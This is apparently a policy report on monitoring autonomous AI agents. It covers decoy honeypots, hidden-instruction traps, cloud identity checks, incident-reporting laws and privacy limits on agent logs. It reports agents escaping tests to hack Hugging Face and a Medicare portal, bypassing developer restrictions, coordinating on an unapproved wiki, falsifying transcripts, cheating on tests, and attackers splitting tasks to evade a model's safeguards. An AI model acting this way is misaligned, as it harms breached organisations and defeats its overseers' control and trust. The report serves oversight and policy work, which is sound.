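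These counts are probably too low, because the test catches only agents that obey hidden instructions. Many did in 2024, but developers have since trained their models to resist them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues found in *Say Shibboleth* (2026) that the technique is unreliable against the strongest models, and warn that it reveals the trap to the attacker. The security company NebuSec tried it directly on an attack agent eight times without success, according to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*. Palisade's low count for 2025 could therefore mean that few agents were attacking, or that most no longer obeyed the hidden instructions.

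Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that rely on a requirement instead of a trick. The services offer something an attacker wants, such as login credentials, but first ask for a written justification or the name of the model making the request. Different models write in recognisable styles. Using the stated names and the writing style, the researchers identified which of 15 models was behind an attack about 90% of the time. In a separate test of four harnesses, the software that wraps a model and carries out its actions, they identified the right one in 92% of runs. Writing style remained useful when the researchers told the agents to hide their identity.

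This method identifies the software, not the person using it, and thousands of people may run the same model. It would still let an authority see which models attackers prefer and alert their developers. Decoys also work less well once attackers expect them. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19% when they did not.

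Large companies run decoys on a much bigger scale. Amazon's MadPot network has tens of thousands of them and records almost two billion interactions a day, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026). On one decoy, an intruder carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes with no syntax errors. Amazon reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the server's unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing mistake, while a fixed script could have worked as fast but could not have used tools it wasn't written for. Even with a complete record of the session, Amazon had only moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

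Decoys occasionally capture attacking agents' instructions, plans and reported findings, which website logs almost never contain. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes how agents sent this material to Amazon's MadPot decoys by mistake between 3 October and mid-November 2026. The records showed that the attackers mainly wanted access keys for AI services, though Amazon could not verify every result the agents had reported.

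NebuSec goes further, using decoys that run code on the attacker's machine. It put the decoys on its public website on 15 November, recorded attack agents on 30 November and verified five attack-agent sessions. Pasquini and colleagues consider comparable methods a form of hacking back and therefore unsuitable for general use. Breaking into a computer is a crime in many countries, even when its owner attacked first.

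Honeypots also attract only agents that are looking for weak servers. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was looking for Australian health statistics and had no reason to visit a decoy.

### Open-weight models on private machines

Self-hosted agents run on open-weight models, whose use the developer cannot monitor. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. A developer that blocks a harmful use of its hosted agents therefore gains some time before a self-hosted agent can do the same thing. Attackers already use open-weight models. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks found DeepSeek, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and an agent program called Hermes Agent. The company found them only because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

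The number of agents a machine can run is roughly the number of tokens it can produce per second divided by the average number each agent uses per second. The averages are low because agents spend much of their time waiting for pages and programs to respond. The figures below are assumptions for illustration.

| Machine | Tokens per second | Agents that use 2 tokens per second | Agents that use 20 tokens per second |
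|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer with one graphics card | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| Rented server with eight AI chips | 5,000 | 2,500 | 250 |

Reading long inputs also takes computing power, so the real numbers could be several times lower. But by the table's figures, five rented servers could support 1,200 busy agents, about as many as took part in the Hugging Face incident, if a model of this size were capable enough. Running a swarm takes a tiny fraction of the many thousands of chips that companies use to train the most advanced models, so an authority that watches only for very large computing projects would not notice it.

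### What a cloud provider can infer

Many people who run open-weight models rent the hardware. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that if developers host a model on rented servers, a host still handles usage data. A cloud provider that sells access to a ready-made model processes every prompt, while one that rents out bare machines normally sees only how heavily they are used and where they connect.

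The provider can learn from those patterns without seeing any content. Training a model keeps many machines busy for days or weeks and moves large amounts of data between them, while running a model produces a load that rises and falls with requests. If the same customer's machines also open thousands of short connections to unrelated websites, the customer may be running a fleet of agents or an ordinary web scraper, which would look much the same. The provider could reasonably ask the customer about this, but could not tell a harmful fleet from a useful one by the patterns alone.

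Chan and colleagues think compute providers could be important partners in overseeing large deployments of agents that no deployer runs. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask model hosts for totals, such as the volume of use by industry and by region. These would help a regulator estimate how many agents work in its sector.

There is no such partner for models on privately owned hardware. Stein and colleagues point out that these models have many small, scattered hosts, so collecting data from them at scale would be difficult. Counting the agents is no easier. Otsuka and colleagues observe that anyone with a model's weights can copy them and run many instances at once, and that nobody can enforce a unique identity for each instance without tying it to particular hardware.

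### Identity checks on cloud customers

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending these rules to companies that rent out AI computing power. Providers would verify customers above a set level of computing, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. One advantage over restricting chip sales is that providers can cut off a customer's access at any time. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold high enough to spare customers who are not developing the most advanced models, so five servers running agents would probably fall well below it.

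In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models capable of assisting cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks rest on a separate 2021 order, but the proposal alone does not require companies to carry them out.

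Identity checks would be most useful after an incident. In 2026, investigators traced some suspicious requests to addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud but could not tell which customer had used them. A provider that had verified its customers' identities could find out from its own records, without monitoring what anyone's agents were doing. For this to work, the checks would have to cover small customers too, which would make renting a server more like opening a bank account.

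Attackers can avoid a cloud provider's identity checks by using somebody else's machine. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model, and the operators of an attack agent sent it their full instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that the agent looks for models that companies have left open to the internet and uses them to plan its attacks. The identity checks would have led an investigator to the exposed model's owner, who was a victim.

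### Controls at payment and tool services

Agents also depend on services that they do not run, such as search engines, email and card payments. A provider can require an account, limit requests and withdraw access, even if the agent runs on a private computer. A bank can stop a suspicious payment and, because it already knows who holds each account, tell an investigator whose money was involved.

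However, few agent visits involve a payment. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, in Cequence's data, 0.2% of agent visits normally ended in a purchase, rising to 3% during early holiday sales in November. Card companies would therefore see about one visit in 500 at ordinary times. In November, 13% of established agents' visits went beyond reading, and most of these involved other consequential actions, such as signing in or managing an account. For these actions, the website is better placed than the bank to require extra confirmation.

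Other tool services can also observe only the requests they each receive, and many do not require users to identify themselves. In the incidents of 2026, agents used a free security scanner and a public web archive to reach other sites. These services could require accounts to identify a handful of agents, but that would inconvenience every researcher and reader who uses them.

### Agents that no method would reveal

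Someone could run an open-weight model on a computer at home, as an agent that uses their browser, internet connection and passwords and makes a few requests an hour. The agent would look like an ordinary customer to a website, and its payments would look ordinary to the bank. No developer or deployer would have a log, and no cloud provider would be involved. An identifier would help only if the owner chose to use one, and a honeypot would help only if the agent went looking for weak servers. Work that stays on the computer, such as reading files or planning, leaves no trace outside it.

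If such an agent caused harm, an investigator could still trace it to its owner through the account or internet address and examine the computer. But authorities have no routine way to know how many of these agents exist, what they do, or whether any is about to cause harm. Most of them probably do harmless tasks such as sorting email, and their owners would expect that to stay private.

### Displacement to unmonitored agents

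Critics can argue that monitoring would only drive criminals from hosted agents to open-weight models that nobody monitors, leaving authorities to watch the honest majority. The Symantec case gives this argument some support. The operators used other people's models, which kept them anonymous and let them avoid the account bans that a provider would have imposed.

But the operators looked for models on the internet instead of moving to private hardware, where nobody could have seen them. One of the models they found was a decoy that recorded their instructions. Cost also mattered to them, since running a model takes money and the victims were paying. The attackers in Amazon's records also searched for keys to AI services, so they evidently still found hosted models attractive. Attackers driven off a monitored service may therefore be at least as likely to steal access, which leaves its own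 traces, as to move to a private machine.

Monitoring would still be useful even if every determined criminal switched to private hardware. Most of the known incidents of 2026 involved developers' own test agents, and a company that is careless with its tests has no reason to move them to private hardware to avoid its own logs. Hijacked agents also stay on the systems where their owners run them. Criminals who did switch would have to pay for expensive hardware and use models that are months behind the best.

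Records from hosted agents would give a biased picture of misuse. If the most serious attackers leave monitored services first, a fall in recorded misuse could mean that there is less misuse, or only that less of it is visible. Nobody has published a before-and-after measurement that would separate the two. Researchers could make one with decoys like those of Pasquini and colleagues, by recording which models attackers use and checking whether the share of open-weight models rises after providers of hosted agents tighten their monitoring.

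## Duties to report agent incidents to authorities

Reporting duties can let authorities learn of agent incidents they did not detect. In July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, those in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and Australia has announced plans for one. Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has escaped from a test.

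### Who must report, and how soon

A reporting duty specifies which companies must report, what triggers a report, the deadline, the recipient and what the report must contain. It may also protect those who report. When the deadline starts can matter as much as its length. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, so a 15-day limit running from the event would have expired on 4 July, before OpenAI knew what had happened. Existing laws avoid this by tying the start to the company's knowledge. California's deadline runs from discovery. In New York and Illinois, it runs from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer gains nothing by postponing a formal finding.

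| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of very large models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California |
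| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same | The same | As in New York | State emergency agency and attorney general; for imminent danger, as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities |
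| White House demand (October 2026) | AI companies | Security incidents involving their models | None announced | None announced |
| Australia's planned law | AI companies | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents | Not yet set | Not yet set |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House bill) | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | Evading oversight, theft of a model, dangerous capabilities | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce |
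| S. 5601 (Senate bill) | Large AI suppliers to the Pentagon | Acute national security risk | 72 hours | Defense Department |

The state laws cover whoever trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but not companies that only run agents. If a travel start-up builds a booking agent on another company's model, any duty to report falls on the model's developer, which may have promised to keep no record of what the agent did. Article 73 could apply to the start-up, but only if its agent counted as high-risk. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then.

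The White House demand is the least formal of these rules. President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The group later told Axios that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security duty, not voluntary. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it is unclear how the government would check compliance or punish companies that don't report. The task force is also reviewing how companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* says its recommendations are due within 120 days, or by around the beginning of February 2027.

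Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach. They include mandatory reporting within a set period, but the length of that period is still unclear, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government plans to introduce the law in parliament in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome such a law and acknowledged that they can currently choose whether to notify the government, Reuters reported.

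### "Critical safety incidents" in the US state laws

The three states define a critical safety incident identically. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, that results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
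- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

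Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare breach caused injuries or damage on this scale, so only the deception clause could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the Hugging Face case under that clause. The agents bypassed restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them, which may count as deception, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skills, not deception. The hardest condition to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack caused little financial damage and hurt nobody.

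Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. That finding makes deception more plausible but is weak evidence of a risk of mass harm. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

The definition also requires a developer to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether to report, and either question may take a long investigation to answer. Arnold and Llerena object that producing this information is the purpose of a report and should not be a condition for making one.

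### "Serious incidents" in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Industry has widely criticised these terms as vague, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

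The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, appears to go further. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission includes them in its guidelines, but Fischer and Presta note that these are not binding.

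Read narrowly, the definition covers a break-in only if it leads to one of the listed harms, and the attack on Hugging Face arguably did not. The Commission could reply that the definition includes indirect harm and does not say whether damage to computer systems is harm to property. Only the EU's courts can give a binding answer.

Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 55 covers models under test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the reporting rules because the test was internal and the model unreleased. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rules apply when a model escapes a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't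 Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models a company never releases. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but future incidents may not be.

According to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their July incidents before going public. OpenAI also filed a report on the German-language wiki that its agents had used as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that case hard to fit into the definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, no infrastructure failed and nobody has identified a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission has not said when the report arrived or under which provision OpenAI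 filed it.

Hennis suggests that OpenAI had little to gain from a narrow reading, because it had just promised to disclose more. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The reports still left questions open, and in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

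### The two cases under each rule

| Rule | Attack on Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Doubtful; depends on the deception clause | Probably not; no injury, major damage or known deception of OpenAI |
| New York and Illinois | Not yet in force; the same doubt would arise | Not yet in force; probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed; OpenAI reported it anyway | Disputed for the same reasons |
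| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No; the agents were not a high-risk system | No, for the same reason |
| White House demand | Would count, but happened earlier | Would count, but happened earlier |
| Australia's planned law | A cyber incident, but the law may not reach events abroad | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, if the department had designated the model | Unclear |
| S. 5601 | Probably not | Probably not |

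On the evidence so far, none of the laws in force at the time clearly required a report of either case. Under the House bill, the Hugging Face attack would probably count as an attempt to evade human oversight, because the agents left their test environment and coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The Medicare agent got past the portal's protections, but it is less clear that it tried to evade OpenAI's. S. 5601 mostly concerns threats to models, such as espionage, theft and sabotage, whereas in both of these cases the model was the intruder.

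If the deadlines had applied, OpenAI would have met them all in the Hugging Face case. It noticed the attack on 19 July and announced its responsibility on 21 July, a day before a 72-hour limit would have expired. In the Medicare case it would have missed them all, because it had documented the breach by 12 August but emailed Services Australia on 10 September. A report would have been due by 15 August under a 72-hour limit, 17 August under the Code's five-day limit and 27 August under California's rule.

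But none of those reports would have gone to Australia. SB 53 lets California pass a report to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the US federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. A law requiring developers to warn the owner of the affected system would have helped Services Australia more than any rule now in force, and would work wherever the developer is based.

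### Cybersecurity laws that apply to the victim

General cybersecurity laws mainly require the organisation whose systems were breached to report the incident. In the United States, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule covers incidents on a company's own systems, so it would not normally require a developer to disclose that its agent had broken into someone else's. All 50 states also require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data, according to the broadcaster CNA.

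The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, as well as central government bodies. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage. An agent copied unpublished statistics in Australia. If this happened at a European ministry, the ministry might reasonably conclude that the incident was not significant and that no report was due.

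The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require US operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in 2024 and later moved its target for finishing it to May 2026.

These laws would cover an agent's attack on a power company as fully as a human's. But the victim can report an intrusion only after noticing it, and may not know that an agent was responsible. In the early warning NIS2 requires, the victim must state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries, but not whether AI was involved. An authority could receive hundreds of these warnings without learning how many involved agents. In the Medicare case, the developer knew about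 the breach first but had no clear duty to report it, and the victim could not have reported it before OpenAI's email arrived.

### What a report must contain

SB 53 requires incident reports to give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York and Illinois require the same. A report on the Hugging Face attack that met these requirements might fill a page. Arnold and Llerena list what it could leave out, such as how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had received, which safeguards OpenAI had switched off, and whether earlier incidents had given warning. Investigators need these details to judge whether the same thing could happen with a product that customers use.

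The EU's Code requires much more. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, signatories must report the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective measures. They must update the report every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final version within 60 days.

Companies need time for this, and requiring a complete report can delay the first warning, as OpenAI's own investigation did in the Medicare case. Several rules therefore separate a quick notice from the full account. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, and the House bill lets companies file a first disclosure in good faith and complete it later. The state laws let developers amend their reports.

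### Incidents that nobody has noticed

Reporting deadlines do not help while the company is unaware of the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, longer than any single reporting period in the table. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* criticises the EU rules for the same reason, since they depend on the provider noticing the incident first.

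A duty to report incidents only once a company discovers them may even discourage companies from looking, because a developer that leaves its old records unread has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar effect with risk assessments. If only the results trigger a report, a company has a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments, so they recommend minimum requirements for the assessments. The equivalent for incidents would be a duty to search for them.

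The Code contains a modest version of this, requiring each signatory to look for incidents in sources such as press reports and research papers, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report them to the signatory. It also suggests monitoring public forums, which Hennis believes would have revealed the wiki. A duty to search stored logs would find more but could be expensive, as OpenAI's review of 7 billion runs shows. A regulator could limit the cost by requiring searches only of test runs in which an agent reached the open internet, where many of the known incidents began.

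Outsiders can also report, but few official channels suit them. SB 53 allows any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, but California is required to review only the developers' reports. In the EU, Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a complaints tool that is open to everyone but does not cover breaches of Article 55. The EU's anonymous whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to the provider, and a separate complaints channel is for companies that build on the provider's model. Independent researchers like those who found the wiki therefore seem to have no formal way to complain about a model's developer. They can still write to the AI Office or publish what they find, as these researchers did.

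### Employees who report

A company's staff sometimes know about incidents that authorities don't. According to TNW, Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything. An employee who knew of such a case could report it, but might lose their job.

California and Illinois bar developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. California lets those employees sue (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the person who reported and quarterly summaries for directors. New York's law has no such protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*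 (2026).

Protection in California and Illinois extends only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the servers running and notices agents posting on a stranger's website may not qualify. The narrow definition of an incident also limits what employees can safely disclose. If the law did not require OpenAI to report the wiki, its silence was not a breach that an employee could disclose under this protection. The employee would have to show a catastrophic risk to be protected.

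### Near misses and other incidents without harm

A rule that requires reports only after death or major damage would cover disasters that the authorities would probably hear about anyway. It would have missed the failed attempts to hack the US Department of Education and Canada's national library. It would also miss a case that Anthropic reported to the State Department, in which a test model submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and one more in May. The department processed none of them and its systems were not compromised, but an official would still want to know that agents were submitting applications.

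The usual reply is to require reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Hennis points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, but the Code mentions them three times. For example, a signatory must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. This obliges companies to use what they learn from near misses, but not to report them to the AI Office.

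Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe situations from US pilots and air traffic controllers, and it removes the names before analysing them. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Küsters also draws on aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The AI Office has no comparable investigators for tests of AI models.

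Arnold and Llerena would base the trigger on what the government could learn from a report. Unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and failures of a company's security would qualify, even without harm. They would keep these reports short and reserve more demanding disclosures for the serious cases that today's laws cover. Australia's planned law and the House bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* also include triggers that do not depend on harm.

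Broad reporting triggers can be hard to apply. "Misaligned behaviour" could include every time a model cheats on a test, and METR has found that models routinely attempt this on its hardest tasks. It would be easier to apply a rule that developers must report whenever their agent enters, or tries to enter, another organisation's system without permission. That would cover Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the failed probes, but not cheating that stays inside the test. It would also not cover the visa applications, which went through a form that anyone may use, so an authority might need a separate rule for agents that submit false information.

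### Harm from several agents together

It can be obvious who should report an incident even when it involves many agents, as in the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI ran them all. Deciding who should report is harder when the agents come from different companies and each behaves acceptably on its own.

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one incident. They cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose although nobody had agreed to raise them. If AI agents set those prices, no provider would have a malfunction to report, and none could see the others' instructions. Harm can also build up through many small steps. In a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers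 split the work into harmless-looking tasks, hiding their full purpose from Anthropic's Claude model. Fernández Ashman and colleagues doubt that the draft guidance would clearly make such a case reportable.

They want the guidance to recognise harm from interactions between systems and from repeated events, and to give users, researchers and civil society groups a way to report. Reports from these groups would probably help more with cases like the fuel market. Even under a broad definition, a provider that sees only its own agent will rarely recognise its share in a wider problem, while a motorists' association or a competition authority can see the prices at every petrol station. They could not name the responsible agents in their reports, so an authority would have to obtain the companies' logs and compare them.

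### Late reports and too many reports

Companies have commercial reasons to delay bad news, and penalties in the United States are small for the largest companies. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

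Limited legal protection for companies that report incidents gives them a reason to report promptly. Under Australia's plans, companies that report on time would receive some protection from penalties. The US critical-infrastructure law largely prevents the government from using a company's report as the basis for enforcement against that company. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so competitors and journalists cannot use those laws to obtain them.

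These protections have drawbacks. If a prompt report excused everything, a careless company could report the same failure every month without consequences. Protection could instead cover the incident but not an earlier failure to fix a known flaw or an attempt to conceal the event. Australia is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent AI from causing harm, and would have to decide how far a prompt report protects a company from prosecution. Keeping reports secret also delays warnings to others. California will publish only an annual summary without names, starting in 2027, so a website owner could wait many months to learn about a tactic that agents had already used elsewhere.

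Too many reports could be as unhelpful as too few. If each of OpenAI's more than 100 notifications to other organisations had also required separate reports to three states, the AI Office and the Commerce Department, officials would have received more than 500 reports, many of them about minor activity. The state laws partly address this by letting a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead, once the state recognises that rule as equivalent. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also required independent audits.

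Arnold and Llerena suggest reserving rapid reports for the few incidents that need an immediate response and collecting the rest in periodic summaries, which companies could also combine and anonymise. Large developers already send California a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and they could report minor incidents on the same schedule. However, a company could misjudge a serious incident and leave it for the next summary. The Medicare breach initially looked minor because the agent had read aggregate statistics and no patient records. A rule could avoid that judgement by requiring immediate notice whenever an agent enters a government system without permission, whatever data it obtains.

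## Legal powers to obtain agent records and the privacy limits on them

An incident report is a company's own account of what its agent did, so an authority needs the underlying records to check it. The authority's right to obtain those records depends on whose activity they describe. The test agents behind most of the known incidents had no customers, so their logs are largely the developer's own business records, and privacy law seldom seriously limits access to them. A personal agent's log describes tasks done for a particular person, who may have a right to keep it from the state.

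### Whose activity a log records

Data protection law in the EU and the UK covers any information that relates to an identifiable person. A deployer can link each run to a user's account, so the log is that user's personal data even if it contains no name. It may also contain other people's data. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, gives the example of an agent that goes through a user's contacts to send invitations. Malcolm is an executive director of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Those contacts did not choose the agent and may not know that its log mentions them.

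Many countries protect communications more strictly than other personal data, so it also matters whether a log contains the user's communications. An instruction to an agent resembles a message, but the agent's later steps are harder to classify because no person wrote them. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests one answer by describing agents as proxies that read information, fill in forms and draft messages inside a user's account, within the limits of the user's permission and with no separate right to be there. On this view, a search that an agent makes for a user is the user's search, and the log should have the same protection as the user's own browsing history.

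US courts disagree on whether an AI service is a third party or a tool. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York held that a defendant who used Claude to prepare for possible criminal charges had disclosed the material to a third party and could not claim lawyer-client confidentiality. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan treated ChatGPT as a tool and protected a litigant's preparations. National Law Review's *When AI Becomes the Third Party* explains that the courts also applied different legal tests, because preparations for a lawsuit generally lose their protection only if an opponent is likely to see them. Neither case settles whether police can read an agent's log without a warrant, but a court deciding that would face a similar choice.

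### What a log of errands reveals

Suppose a person asks an agent, in one month, to find a fertility clinic, move an appointment with a psychiatrist, compare rents for one-bedroom flats, and ask a divorce lawyer about fees without using the couple's shared email account. A detective following this person might see two of the visits. The agent's log would show all four tasks, along with the options the user rejected and why. In arguing for warrant requirements, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, compares the detail in a single chat thread to that in a handwritten diary. An agent's log would also show which messages were sent and what the user paid.

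The amount of detail in agent records depends on how people use their agents. Someone who uses an agent only to book restaurants reveals little more than the restaurants would know. Logs can also be misleading, because agents open pages that their users never asked for. Some agents in 2026 tried to hack websites while answering ordinary questions. Treating an agent's searches as the user's own would protect the user's privacy, but an investigator could then wrongly blame the user for what the agent did.

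### US constitutional protection after *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. To search for evidence of a crime, police usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause. The third-party doctrine is a large exception, under which people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. If the doctrine covered AI agents, the Constitution would not stop police from reading a user's instructions to an agent without a warrant.

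The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of records showing which phone masts a person's phone connected to. Such records reveal a great deal about a person's life, and people can hardly avoid producing them. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, went further. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had obtained a warrant for the anonymised locations of all phones within 150 metres during one hour. Google supplied data on 19 users. Police then obtained two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

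The Court held that obtaining even two hours of this data is a search, even though Google held it and Chatrie had switched on the feature that recorded it. It compared the data to emails, documents and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as a two-part test of how sensitive the data are and whether the person shared them because they wanted the company itself to have and use them. Applied to a hotel booking, the test would probably protect only some of the records. There is a strong case for requiring a warrant for the deployer's log, because it can be very revealing and the user shares an instruction only to get a task done. But the user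 does want the hotel to know the guest's name and dates, and the card payment closely resembles the bank records in a 1976 precedent, which the Court distinguished but did not overrule. Police might therefore be able to piece together much of the booking from the hotel's and bank's records without seeing the user's instruction.

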